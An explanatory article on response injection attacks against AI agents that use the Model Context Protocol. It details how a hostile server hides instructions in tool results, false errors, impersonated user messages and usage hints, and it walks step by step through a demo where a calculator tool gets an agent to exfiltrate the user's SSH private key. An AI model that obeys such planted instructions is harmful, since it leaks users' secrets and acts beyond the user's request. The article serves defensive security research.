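# Response injection in the Model Context Protocol: how a malicious tool server takes over an AI agent's session

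## How an AI agent reads what a tool server sends back

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Through MCP, an AI assistant can search a code repository, look up a customer record or book a flight by calling a separate program, the server. The server's reply goes into the text that the assistant's language model reads next. In a response injection attack, whoever controls the server writes instructions for the model into that reply. If the attack works, the assistant pursues the attacker's goal instead of the user's.

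### The context and the agent loop

A large language model generates text by continuing the text it is given, which is called its context. The context includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever earlier steps have added. The model retains nothing between outputs except what it learned in training, so the application supplies the full context each time.

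A model only produces text, and an agent is a model inside a program that acts on some of that text. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call containing the tool's name and arguments. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the model's context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, set this loop out as pseudocode. With the symbols slightly simplified, two lines do most of the work:

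$$a \leftarrow \mathrm{LLM}(S, T, C, P, Q)$$

$$C \leftarrow C \cup \{a, R\}$$

Here $S$ and $T$ are the descriptions of the servers and their tools, $P$ is the system prompt, $Q$ is the user's query and $C$ is the conversation so far. The model's output $a$ is either a tool call or a final answer, and $R$ is what the tool returned. The attack enters at the second line, which adds $R$ to $C$, and $C$ is an input to every later pass through the first line. Real applications trim or summarise long contexts to save space, but the basic loop has no step that removes tool results from untrusted servers.

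### The parts of MCP, and one weather query

Before MCP, developers often had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a tool. MCP replaces these connectors with one format and three roles. The host is the application the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is the program that offers tools. The client is a component of the host that connects to exactly one server, so a host with four servers runs four clients. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of Visual Studio Code connected to two servers. One is from the software company Sentry and runs on Sentry's own platform, and the other runs on the user's computer and gives access to files. Remote and local servers exchange the same kind of messages with their clients.

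MCP's software development kits had close to half a billion monthly downloads in July 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post. Faisal (2026) reports an Anthropic figure of more than 700 million for that November. Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025, and the existing maintainers kept control of technical decisions (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

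The specification's own running example is a weather service. Suppose a user asks for the weather in New York. Following the messages in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the exchange goes like this:

1. Before the question arrives, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The reply describes a tool named `get_weather`, with a sentence on its purpose and a schema that requires one argument, a city name or zip code. The host puts this description into the context.
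2. The user's question joins the context. The model reads all of it and writes a call to `get_weather` with the location "New York".
3. The host hands the call to the right client, which sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request with an identifying number. The specification recommends that a person should be able to refuse the call at this point.
4. The server replies under the same number with a short text: 72°F, partly cloudy.
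5. The host adds that text to the conversation.
6. The model reads the context again, now longer by one call and one result, and writes an answer for the user.

The client uses the number in steps 3 and 4 to match a reply to its request. The number doesn't verify that the temperature is 72°F, and the model usually can't check, because it made the call to get information it didn't have. The person who approved the call in step 3 did so before the server replied.

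The sample code in the Model Context Protocol documentation performs step 5 in a single line, which appends the result's content to the conversation. The documentation lets each application decide how to manage the context it receives. Some hosts may well filter the result at this point, but Zhao and colleagues describe inserting it directly, with no filtering or validation, as a common design among the hosts of 2025. Claude alone handled more than 1.2 billion tool calls a month through MCP-compatible integrations in the first quarter of 2026, according to ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*.

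### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

The name "prompt injection" echoes SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the equivalent weakness in language models to OpenAI, calling it "command injection". The same month a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on the model GPT-3 were open to something like SQL injection, using the phrase "prompt injection". The programmer Simon Willison arrived at the term independently that September and popularized it.

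Those early cases were direct prompt injection, in which the person using the system types hostile instructions into the model's input. For instance, a translation service puts an instruction to translate in front of whatever the user enters. If the user enters an instruction to drop the translation and write something else, the model may follow it, and the service's developer loses control of the product.

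Indirect prompt injection reaches the model inside content it has to process, such as a web page, an email or a CV. The victim is usually the user, and the attacker is whoever wrote the content. Kai Greshake and colleagues described such attacks in a February 2023 paper that used the term in its title and covered several applications built around language models.

Both work because the model receives instructions and data in one stream. The context is a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model operates on. Hosts add markers to show where the user's message starts and where a tool result starts, but these markers are also tokens, and the model has to learn in training how much weight to give them. Training can make a model much more likely to follow the user's text than a tool's text, but it does not guarantee this, and an attacker can look for wording that makes the model follow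 the tool's text instead. Databases can separate the two more firmly, because a programmer can send the command and the data separately, and the database engine determines what the command is before it handles the data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a fix of that kind, because language models do not distinguish between data and instructions.

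An agent told to ignore anything in a tool result that looks like an instruction would be close to useless. If a booking server rejects a flight because the departure date is in the past, for example, it will reply that the date must be in the future. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends passing that message to the model so that it can correct the date and try again. A malicious order can have the same grammar as an honest correction. They differ in whether the user would want the agent to comply, and the agent can't determine that from the wording.

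### Response injection and its attacker

Response injection is a form of indirect prompt injection in which an attacker places instructions for the model in an MCP server's reply. The agent is hijacked if it then pursues the attacker's goal with the user's permissions. Zhao and colleagues give a mild example. A user asks an agent to book a flight, and the agent calls a flight tool, which reserves the ticket. The tool's reply also includes an instruction to book a particular hotel through a second tool, though the user never asked for a hotel.

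The assumed attacker is a developer who publishes a malicious server on a public platform and waits for people to install it. This developer writes all the code and documentation, follows the protocol and may even use the official development kit. In this scenario, users act in good faith, the host and client work as designed, and nobody has planted a backdoor in the model. The attack therefore needs no software bug in the ordinary sense.

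Publishing a server is easy. Zhao and colleagues cite a count of more than 16,000 public servers in August 2025, the vast majority from community developers, and they found that the main listing sites had not yet set up robust auditing. Anthropic's directory for Claude is far smaller, with over 950 servers in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A user who needs something unusual will probably look outside it.

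An attacker can also buy a server that people already trust, or break into its developer's account. Updates can help hide the change. Zhao and colleagues point out that setup instructions for a local server may include a flag that makes the host fetch the latest version at every launch. A user who inspected the source code on the first day may therefore be running different code a month later. With a remote server, the attacker can change the code without sending the user an update, because it runs on the operator's machines and the user never had a copy.

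An attacker can also control the service behind a non-malicious server, such as the database from which a weather server takes its forecasts. The attacker then has somewhat less control over what the agent reads, since the server's code may trim or reformat the data. Any free text the server passes on still ends up in the agent's context.

An attacker who runs the server controls everything it returns and when. The server receives the arguments of each call, so it can answer a thousand queries correctly and save the hostile reply for one that looks worthwhile. Zhao and colleagues describe an investment tool that gives accurate analysis at first, then urges the user to buy a particular stock. Someone who tested that tool before installing it would probably have seen only the accurate analysis.

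The attacker controls one tool server, but not the model, the user's words or the other servers. Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol specification, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the full history stays with the host. This separation mostly restricts what a server can read. A weather server cannot see what the user's mail server returned, but its own reply enters the same context, and the model reading that context can call both servers. A weather server that has no right to send email can therefore put a request to send one in its reply, and a model that has that right will read it.

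A malicious local server may not need response injection. Its code runs on the user's machine and, unless the user has restricted it, can read files or install a backdoor before the model reads any of the server's output. Response injection matters more when the attacker lacks this access because the server is remote or sandboxed, or when the target is an account that only the agent can reach.

### Two meanings of "session"

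A hijack takes over the agent's running task, often called its session. The session consists of the context built up so far and the permissions the user has granted, such as access to a mailbox or the right to run commands. Both are on the host's side.

A connection session, by contrast, is the state that a client and a server keep about each other. The first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), described MCP as a "stateful session protocol". According to a later proposal on the Model Context Protocol site, an opening handshake created this state, which lasted as long as the connection did. The July 2026 version dropped these sessions, and according to the current Model Context Protocol draft, an open connection "is not a conversation or session". The change does not stop response injection, because the attack needs only one request and one reply, and the reply will still be in the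 host's context even if the connection closes straight afterwards.

### Other names for the attack

Response injection has no settled name. Zhao and colleagues use "tool output attack", a wider category that also includes false information, phishing links and replies so large that they overload the client. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, uses "prompt injection to tool hijacking", which names both the cause and the outcome. Other labels include "tool response manipulation", "contaminated output" and "advanced tool poisoning", which may not all mean exactly the same thing. The last is easy to confuse with plain tool poisoning, where the hostile instructions are in a tool's description and the model reads them before any call.

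"Context hijacking" would be an apt name for response injection, but the term already had another meaning. AirGapAgent, a 2024 design for privacy-conscious agents, used it for an attack in which a third party misrepresents the situation so that an agent reveals private data its task does not require. A malicious server could attempt this through response injection, but an attacker might also use response injection for other purposes, and the third party in AirGapAgent's definition need not be an MCP server.

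## The parts of a response that can carry instructions

The weather server in the earlier example answered with one line of text. A tool result can hold a good deal more, and the server writes all of it. Here is a slightly fuller harmless result, adapted from the weather examples in the Model Context Protocol specification:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
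      "text": "New York: 22.5°C, partly cloudy",
      "annotations": { "audience": ["assistant"] }
    }
  ],
  "structuredContent": {
    "temperature": 22.5,
    "conditions": "Partly cloudy",
    "humidity": 65
  },
  "isError": false
}
```

The `content` list holds items for the model or the user to read, `structuredContent` holds typed data that a program can process, and `isError` marks a failed call. The first field, `resultType`, became required in the 28 July 2026 version, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Its other value, `input_required`, means the server needs more input before it completes the call.

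*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), a measurement study of several agent frameworks, describes the same unfiltered insertion of results as Zhao and colleagues did in 2025. The specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs, but an attacker who runs the server can ignore this requirement.

The user often sees less than the model does. The specification recommends that applications signal when a tool runs and show the user the arguments before sending them, but it doesn't recommend showing the results. Many hosts put the result in a panel that the user has to open. Even the arguments can be hard to see. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) compared seven clients and found limited visibility of arguments in two, Gemini CLI and Langflow. In a third, Cursor, the user saw a request to add some numbers while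 a hidden argument carried the contents of private files.

### Text, media, resources and annotations

Text is the simplest carrier, since the server can write anything in it and most clients pass it to the model. Images and audio arrive as encoded files with a label for the format. A model that accepts images can read instructions written in a picture, and a filter that searches only text will miss them. A user who opens the picture could read them too, unless the attacker has made them faint or tiny.

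Clients differ in which of these items they forward to the model. According to *Structured Content vs Content*, a June 2026 survey of open-source clients' source code, the coding agents Cline and Roo Code forward only text and images. The agent framework crewAI forwards only the text of the first item in the list, so an instruction in the second item would not reach its model.

A server can also return a link to a resource, which is MCP's term for data such as a file or a database schema. The link consists of an address, a free-text name and usually a free-text description. The content at the address enters the context only if the client fetches it, and the host decides whether and how to include it. If the address is an ordinary web address, the client may fetch the page directly, and whoever controls the page could change it between a security check and the fetch.

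An embedded resource includes the content itself and an address, both of which the server chooses. The specification's example returns a few lines of source code under the address `file:///project/src/main.rs`. The protocol's rules for resources don't require such an address to match a real file on disk, so a hostile server can return its own text under an address that looks like part of the user's project. If the client passes on the address with the text, the model may treat the text as the user's own code. If the host doesn't display the text, the user may never see it.

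Any of these items can have annotations, which are hints to the client about the intended audience (`user`, `assistant` or both), the priority from 0 to 1, and the time of the last change. An honest server might mark a long technical log for the assistant and a short summary for the user. A hostile server can mark its instructions for the assistant only, without having to justify the hint, and a client that follows it would then send the instructions to the model without showing them to the user.

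### Error results

MCP has two kinds of error. A protocol error means the request itself was wrong, for example because it named a tool that doesn't exist. It replaces the result and consists of a numeric code and a short message. A tool execution error is a normal tool result with `isError` set to true. It covers cases where an outside service is down, a value is out of range or a business rule forbids the action. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients *may* show protocol errors to the model, and they *should* show it tool execution errors so it can correct itself and retry.

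The boundary between the two used to be less clear. The November 2024 version of the Model Context Protocol listed "invalid arguments" as a protocol error and "invalid input data" as a tool execution error, and a developer could reasonably put a bad date under either. According to a later proposal, this mattered because clients caught protocol errors themselves, so the model never received the reason its call had failed. When a user gave a travel date without a year, the code editor Cursor typically sent a date in 2024 and then repeated the same failing call three times. The proposal moved all argument validation failures into tool execution errors, which the model can read. The November 2025 version of the protocol already had the present rule on forwarding.

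This rule is sensible, and the proposal's stated aim was to let models fix their mistakes without human intervention. In the earlier flight example, the server's text changed the agent's next action, as the designers intended, though the user may notice only that the booking took a second longer.

A hostile server can use the same arrangement. It sets the error flag itself, and nothing in the protocol verifies that the call failed, so it might complete the booking and then report a failure, or reject every call on purpose. It also writes the error message. An honest server would use the message to ask for a corrected date, but a hostile one might tell the agent to call another tool first, or to retry with the contents of a particular file as an extra argument. The client is supposed to forward such messages, and the model has learned to respond to an error by doing something different.

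Error messages often include instructions for fixing a problem, so a hostile instruction is probably less conspicuous in an error message than in a weather report. Experiments would need to test whether it also succeeds more often. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on agents that use MCP, treats the false error as a separate class of attack.

If the client blocked every error that sends the agent to a different tool, it would block legitimate errors too. Suppose a shop's server keeps a shopping basket for each customer and deletes it after some days. The specification advises that a call to a deleted basket should return a tool execution error saying so, and the model can then create a new basket with a different tool. Replacing the server's wording with a fixed code would also remove useful information. The specification's sample error for a flight date in the past,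 for example, includes the current date, which the model may not have.

An error message can lead an agent to choose the wrong tool even when the message is accurate and there is no attacker. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes what happens when a user removes a server but continues an old conversation. The removed tools still appear in the conversation history, so the model may pick one of them. The host tries to call it, the call fails, and the host sends the failure message back to the model, which may then choose the wrong tool for the user's task. None of the hosts in the study checked whether the chosen tool still existed.

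Protocol errors give an attacker a second, narrower route. The server writes their messages too, so a client that chooses to show them to the model passes on the server's text. Clients also generate their own errors, and the Model Context Protocol specification asks developers to make sure these can't be mistaken for errors received from the other side. The reverse mistake is harder to prevent. A server can word its error as if the host had written it, for example as a notice about the host's permissions, and the model can identify the real source only from the host's labels.

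### Usage hints before the first call

A server can also send text to the model before the agent calls any tool. The July 2026 version added a request named `server/discover` that clients use to ask what a server supports. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) requires every server to answer this request, though clients don't have to send it. The reply lists protocol versions and capabilities, and it can include an `instructions` field with natural-language guidance for the model on how to use the server. In the specification's example, this field contains one sentence describing the server's weather and resource utilities. The reply can also give the server's name, but the protocol doesn't verify it, and clients should not rely on it for security decisions.

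The field is older than the request. Earlier versions carried it in the opening handshake. Model Context Protocol (2025), a post on the project's official blog, explains that the field is for advice that applies to several tools at once, such as the order in which to call them, and doesn't fit in any single tool's description. The post recommends putting this advice in the model's system prompt, though each host decides whether to do so. The official C# development kit's documentation, also from Model Context Protocol, gives the system prompt as an example of where the text might go.

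The system prompt is a better place for an attacker's text than a tool result, because a model may have learned to give the system prompt more weight than anything a tool returns. If a host puts the hints there, the server's text may get the same weight. The user normally sees neither the system prompt nor the hints, unless the host has a log or settings page that shows them.

The blog post reports a test of the hints across 40 sessions in Visual Studio Code, in which a model reviewed the same code changes through GitHub's official server. In half of them, the server supplied a hint to use three review tools in a certain order. GPT-5-Mini followed that order in 8 of 10 sessions with the hint and 2 of 10 without it. Claude Sonnet 4 followed it in 9 of 10 with the hint and all 10 without. The test shows that a few words from a server can change which tools a model calls. It doesn't estimate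 how often a hostile hint would work, because each model had only ten sessions per condition, both models are now old, and the hint served the user's request.

The post advises server developers to leave out anything unrelated to their tools, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. It advises client developers to show users what each server adds to the context and let them switch it off, which is more useful against an attacker. Users who read the hints would still have to judge them, and legitimate hints can mention other servers. One example hint in the post is that exporting data from a database server requires a file system server's writing tool.

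### Structured data and its text copy

The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added structured tool output. A tool can declare an output schema, for example one that requires a temperature to be a number, and the client can check the structured data against it. Older clients read only the `content` list, so a server that returns structured data should also return the same data there as text.

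The specification recommends this copy but doesn't require it, and has no rule that the client should compare the text with the structured data. The two differ in one of the specification's own examples, where the text gives two users' names and email addresses and the structured data also gives their ID numbers. The schema applies only to the structured data, so it doesn't restrict the text. The structured data can also contain a sentence addressed to the model, because since July 2026 it can be any JSON value, including a plain string.

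Mismatches also occur in honest software. GitLab's command-line tool put its output in the text and only page-number data in the structured part, according to a bug report titled *MCP server*. Claude Code used the structured part instead of the text, so the output never appeared. Another server, Desktop Commander, deliberately sends a text summary alongside structured data for a display widget, according to the server half of *Structured Content vs Content*. The server half covers 22 popular open-source servers, of which 18 sent only text, three sent both forms, and one declared a schema in its code but dropped it before sending. A client that rejected every result whose two forms differed would therefore reject results from some useful servers, and it would have nothing to compare for most servers.

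A hostile server can return an ordinary forecast in one form and instructions in the other. A check that inspects only the forecast will miss the instructions, and so will a user who is shown only the forecast. The instructions still reach the model if the client forwards the form that contains them.

### What each client passes on

The client half of *Structured Content vs Content* covers 19 routes from tool result to model in 18 open-source projects. When a result contains both forms, they do the following:

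| What the model receives | Routes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 10 | Gemini CLI, Cline, Zed |
| Structured data only | 4 | Codex, Visual Studio Code |
| Both | 5 | Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, opencode |

Some clients have more than one way of passing tool results to the model. The agent goose forwards text in ordinary conversation but gives priority to structured data in a mode where the model writes code. Visual Studio Code has a separate route for Claude that forwards both. Opencode converts the entire result into text for the model. That text presumably includes annotations and any metadata the server attached, even if the server's developer meant them only for software.

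Closed-source products have to be tested from outside. In *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, Jim Beno (2026) put a different random marker in each form of a server's response and asked the model to repeat every marker it could see. A repeated marker is good evidence that the form reached the model, because the model couldn't have guessed a random marker. In August 2026 Cursor's model repeated only the markers from the text. Claude Code, the Claude desktop app and the ChatGPT desktop app all gave priority to the structured data. A developer on OpenAI's forum, in *How 'content' and 'structuredContent' in the tool response is handed*, also reported that ChatGPT seemed to ignore the text whenever structured data was present.

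Beno's report also shows that the user and the model can see different things. When the text was empty, Cursor showed the user the structured data in an expandable card but gave the model an empty result. Someone replying on Cursor's forum called this unintended. The error was harmless because the user saw more than the model. An attacker would want the model to see more than the user, which would happen in a client that displays the text but forwards the structured data to the model.

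Fixing the bug could create a security gap. Cursor lets users run their own code after each tool call, which is a natural place for a security check. That code receives only the text and the error flag, which currently cover everything the model reads. If Cursor starts forwarding structured data to the model when the text is empty, as Beno suggests, the check will miss that data unless Cursor also passes it to the user's code.

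Clients may also truncate text. *Reduce Mcp Tool Surface Footprint*, a design note from the PDPP software project, cites OpenAI guidance that the first 512 characters of a server's usage hints should make sense on their own in ChatGPT and Codex. This suggests the rest may not always reach the model, though that isn't explicit in the guidance as cited.

A proposal to clarify which parts of a result the model should see reached MCP's core maintainers. According to Beno, they deferred it in May 2026, which leaves each client to decide.

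## How a returned message takes over the agent's task

Once a client passes hostile text to the model, the attacker still needs the agent to act on it. In *Poison everywhere* (2025), Simcha Kosman, a researcher at the security company CyberArk, showed how this can happen with a calculator tool. In this technique, which Kosman called an "advanced tool poisoning attack", the tool's description is clean and the hostile instruction appears only in what the tool returns.

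### A calculator that asks for a private key

Kosman's calculator has one tool, which adds two numbers and accepts a text argument called a side note. A second, legitimate server lets the agent read files on the user's computer. The attacker wants the user's SSH private key, a file that can let its holder log in to the user's other machines.

Kosman's steps leave out the approval prompts, so the description below of what the user sees assumes that the host shows a call's arguments before sending it, as the MCP specification recommends.

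1. The user asks for the sum of 2 and 3, and the model calls the calculator. The user sees a request to add two numbers and approves it. This uses the permission to call the calculator, which the user meant to give.
2. The calculator's server replies that it needs the contents of the private key before it can add the numbers, and names a file-reading tool that can fetch them. The user sees that the tool has run, but usually has to open a panel to read the reply. The server needs no permission for this, because it is answering a call.
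3. The model treats the reply as a problem to fix and calls the file-reading tool on the honest server. The user sees a request to read a file, with its path, unless they have told the host to stop asking about file reads. This uses the permission to read files, which the user never gave to the calculator.
4. The file server returns the key, and the host adds it to the context. The user sees another completed tool call. The permission is the same as in step 3, and the file server has worked as designed.
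5. The model calls the calculator again with the key in the side note. The user sees a second request to add the same numbers, along with the key if the host displays the whole argument. This uses the calculator permission again, and the attacker now has the key.
6. The server returns 5, and the model gives the user the correct answer. This step needs no further permission.

The agent had permission for every call it made, but together the calls moved a private file to a server that had no right to read it. The user's best chance to stop this was in step 3, because adding two numbers doesn't require a private key. Kosman points out that agents in production may handle thousands of tool calls a minute, far too many for anyone to check by hand.

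*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a study of how agents handle failed calls, uses the term "decision step" for the first model request that contains a failed tool result. Here that request comes between steps 2 and 3. If the model refuses at that point, the attacker gets nothing.

The reply in step 2 is worded as an error, but Kosman's code returns it as ordinary text without setting the `isError` flag. A client that gave extra scrutiny only to flagged errors would therefore miss it.

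### The same attack with clean code

Someone who read the calculator's source code would find the request for the key. Kosman's second version moves the request out of the code. The tool is supposed to return a weather report. It takes a date, sends it to a web service that the attacker runs, and returns whatever the service sends back.

If the date field contains only a date, the service returns an error with an instruction to add the private key after the date, and again names a file-reading tool. The agent fetches the key through a local file server and resends the request with the key in the date field. This time the service returns a temperature of 75°F, and the user gets a forecast.

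A reviewer who inspects the MCP server will find a harmless description and a few lines of code that fetch the weather. The code accepts any text as a date and returns any text as a forecast. The web service marks its error with an HTTP failure status, but the tool ignores the status and passes on the message as a normal result. Plenty of honest developers write tools this carelessly, so the server's developer may be another victim if the attacker has taken over a service the tool depends on.

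Kosman doesn't report how many attempts either demonstration took, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

### Why the model complies

One explanation is that the message looks like a step of the user's task. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on seven models. In one example, a user asks for a workshop announcement based on some notes. An attacker could add an instruction to the notes to print an unrelated word instead of the announcement, or to move the start time from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m. The second instruction results in text that still looks like the requested announcement.

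Attacks of the second kind succeeded more often than attacks with fixed, unrelated goals for every model, both in language tasks and in agents using tools. In language tasks, the difference was 9 to 36 percentage points when the attacker wanted an incorrect answer and 2 to 17 points when the attacker wanted a harmful one. The harmful goals could accompany an otherwise correct answer, as when Kosman's calculator returns the right sum. This is decent evidence that relevance to the task helps an attacker, but the instructions also differed in wording, which may explain part of the difference. The model that wrote the attacks also saw the user's request, which a tool server normally doesn't see.

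Agents' written reasoning also suggests that they follow planted instructions because they mistake them for steps in the task. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) describes a case in which DeepSeek-R1, while searching an email for a deadline extension, found a planted "Click here" button and decided that clicking it would reveal the content the task required. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* similarly interprets its transcripts as showing that models treat the hostile instruction as a prerequisite for the task, but it did not check this against the models' internal workings. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its action.

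In the same study, 10 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In four of them, the model identified the text as a prompt injection before making the harmful call, so mistaking the attack for part of the task can't be the whole explanation.

A second explanation is that agents expect help from error messages. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested this with non-malicious messages. They replayed tasks up to a chosen tool call, made the call fail and varied the error text. When a login had expired and the message gave only the cause, five OpenAI models recovered in 82% of trials on average. Adding an instruction to run a terminal command, which the agents could not do, reduced the average to 45%. For GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the GPT-6 models, recovery fell from 75% to 6%, even though it had a tool for logging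 in.

The wording made almost no difference when the fault was in the agent's own call, such as a missing argument. It mattered for expired logins, missing permissions and rate limits, where the agent can learn about the problem only from the message. Kosman's false error seems to belong with these, because a request to add 2 and 3 has nothing visibly wrong with it and the model has only the server's message to go by. Xu and Wu's experiment shows that agents follow error messages closely, but none of its messages contained a dangerous request. A model that follows error messages closely could still refuse to hand over a private key.

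Evidence also suggests that tool results are generally a poor place for an attacker's instructions. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) compared identical hostile text in tool descriptions and in tool outputs. Across five models built for agent work, the attack succeeded 53.3% of the time in descriptions and 6.7% in outputs. The authors conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and results as data. Their tool-output attacks included fake system markers and editor's notes but not false errors, which might succeed more often.

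The third explanation, which is conjecture, is that developers train models to recover from errors, so the models also try to recover from false ones. Xu and Wu cite research in which training models to diagnose failed calls improved their recovery. Showing that such training also makes models easier to hijack would require comparing otherwise identical models with and without it. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) offers a related speculation that models trust tools because the search results and program outputs in their training examples are usually correct.

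### False errors, fake users and replacement tools

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* classifies hostile responses by their pretext. A false error claims that the call failed and that the agent must follow certain instructions to make it work. In user impersonation, the response is written as a message from the user, who supposedly considers the first task finished and has a more urgent one. In tool transfer, the response claims that the tool the agent called has been replaced by another, which does the harm.

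The benchmark tested false errors and impersonation on the same attack tasks, such as stopping a program on the user's computer. Neither worked consistently better across models. False errors worked more often on Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, impersonation worked more often on GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 resisted nearly all attacks of both kinds. All four models date from 2025 or earlier.

Researchers have tested the mechanism behind impersonation more directly than the explanations for false errors. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical web text in the markers for different speakers, such as the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Since the text was always the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. When text that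 sounded like a model's reasoning was then placed inside the user's markers, the classifier still gave an average probability of 85% that it was reasoning, which shows that the model's internal representation of the speaker depended more on style than on the marker.

This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. In another test, agents summarized a web page that contained a fake user command to upload a file of secrets. Most models ignored the command almost every time. When the page also included forged reasoning that justified the upload in the model's own style, the attack succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts. The page reached the agents as tool output, so an MCP server could put the same kind of text in a tool result.

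Tool transfer is harder to assess from MSB, which tested it only in combination with a tool that asks for information it doesn't need, such as the name of the model. GPT-5 fell for this combination in 75% of cases, but it gave away such information in almost 99% of cases without any redirection, so the result is weak evidence of how well the redirection works. The technique can help an attacker avoid detection, because the first response can be a plain notice that a tool has been replaced. Honest servers retire tools too, so a check on that response alone may find nothing wrong.

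### False data without an instruction

A server can also steer an agent without giving it instructions. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) built a database server with a tool that looks up a person's passkey by name. The user asks which doors Emma can open. The tool returns John's passkey instead of Emma's, and the agent uses it to search the door records. The search is valid and the records are real, but the agent reports John's doors as Emma's.

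This isn't strictly response injection, because the response contains no instruction, but it can have the same result if the agent acts on the answer. For example, an agent that had to revoke Emma's access might lock John out. *MCPXKIT* (2025), an analysis of MCP attacks, describes a commercial example in which a manipulated tool result leads the agent to present malicious links as recommended products.

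Agents often fail to notice wrong data. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) introduced faults into tool results in 1,920 trials with six models. The agents treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. The lower figure may still overstate how often they noticed wrong values, since they also reported problems 26.8% of the time when there were none. Prompting them to check each result did not eliminate the difference between the 91.3% and 58.8% rates. An attacker can choose a plausible wrong value, which would probably be even harder to notice.

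### Reaching another server's tools

Kosman's calculator could not read files, but it could get the agent to read them through another server. Maloyan points out that a response from one server can affect calls to another with nothing tracking where the data came from. The file server therefore cannot distinguish a request for the private key prompted by the user's question from one prompted by the calculator's reply.

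The attacker needs one tool that can reach the data and one that can send it out. Kosman's attack uses the honest server to reach the data and the attacker's server to send it out, but an honest server can also provide both tools. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* connected each agent to a hostile server and to an honest one whose tools could read and write files and make web requests. The hostile instructions were mostly in tool descriptions, but the data could leave by the same routes as in response injection. Of 2,113 successful attacks, 742 reached the attacker's web address through the honest server's tools. In another 1,067, the agent put that address in a call to one of the hostile server's tools.

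Zhao and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which a memo tool saves the user's memo as requested, then returns an instruction for the agent to email the contents to an outside address. An attacker running a remote memo server would already have the memo, so this trick mainly helps an attacker whose server runs on the user's machine without network access.

*Beyond the Protocol* (2025) describes another way to exploit a trusted server, in which a hostile tool description makes the agent do something extra whenever it uses a popular tool.

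The attacker knows only partly what the agent can do. Xu and Wu note that an MCP server receives the same request from a coding agent that can run commands as from a chat application that can't. The server also has no list of the user's other servers, so the attacker can only guess that the file-reading tool named in Kosman's false errors is available. If the guess is wrong, the agent will probably report that it can't continue, and the user may wonder why a calculator would need a private key.

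### Waiting for a worthwhile target

A server that attacks everyone will soon attract attention. Kosman's weather service, as published, requests the key whenever it receives a plain date, so a single test would expose it. The calculator requests the key only if the side note contains the word "addition", and otherwise returns the sum.

Kosman suggests that a real attacker would have the service behave normally until it detected signs of production use. These signs could appear in the arguments, where a company's name in a search query or a customer number in a database lookup may indicate a valuable user. A high rate of calls could be another sign, since a developer trying out a tool is unlikely to call it hundreds of times an hour. In the weather example, the attacker can change these conditions on the web service at any time without touching the MCP server.

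Random attacks are hard to catch by testing. If a server attacks one call in a thousand at random, a hundred test calls will trigger no attack about 90% of the time ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$). Testing with made-up customer numbers may never expose a server that attacks only when it receives a real one, however many test calls are made.

### Effects that outlast the task

Most of these attacks end with the task, but some agents save notes to a memory store or a file, and the host adds those notes to the context when a new task begins. A hostile response can tell the agent to save an instruction there, perhaps worded as one of the user's preferences. In later tasks, the instruction no longer appears as a result from the hostile server, and removing the server won't delete it.

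*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists poisoned memory as one of three routes for indirect prompt injection, along with retrieved content and tool ecosystems such as MCP. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* tested memory poisoning, but counted an attack as successful when the agent read a planted file or made a call that served the attacker, so its figures don't show how long a planted note keeps working.

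An attacker could also use the configuration file where a host often keeps its list of MCP servers. An agent with permission to edit that file could add a server of the attacker's choice. The host might then connect to it the next time it starts, although some hosts may ask the user first. Kosman's article doesn't demonstrate this, but it reprints an attack by the security company Invariant Labs that makes an agent read Cursor's configuration file and send out its contents.

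### Exceptions in agents that write code

In some newer agents, the model writes a program that calls several MCP tools, rather than calling the tools one at a time. The host runs the program in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer. Only the final result enters the model's context, which keeps the context much shorter and should also keep some hostile responses away from the model.

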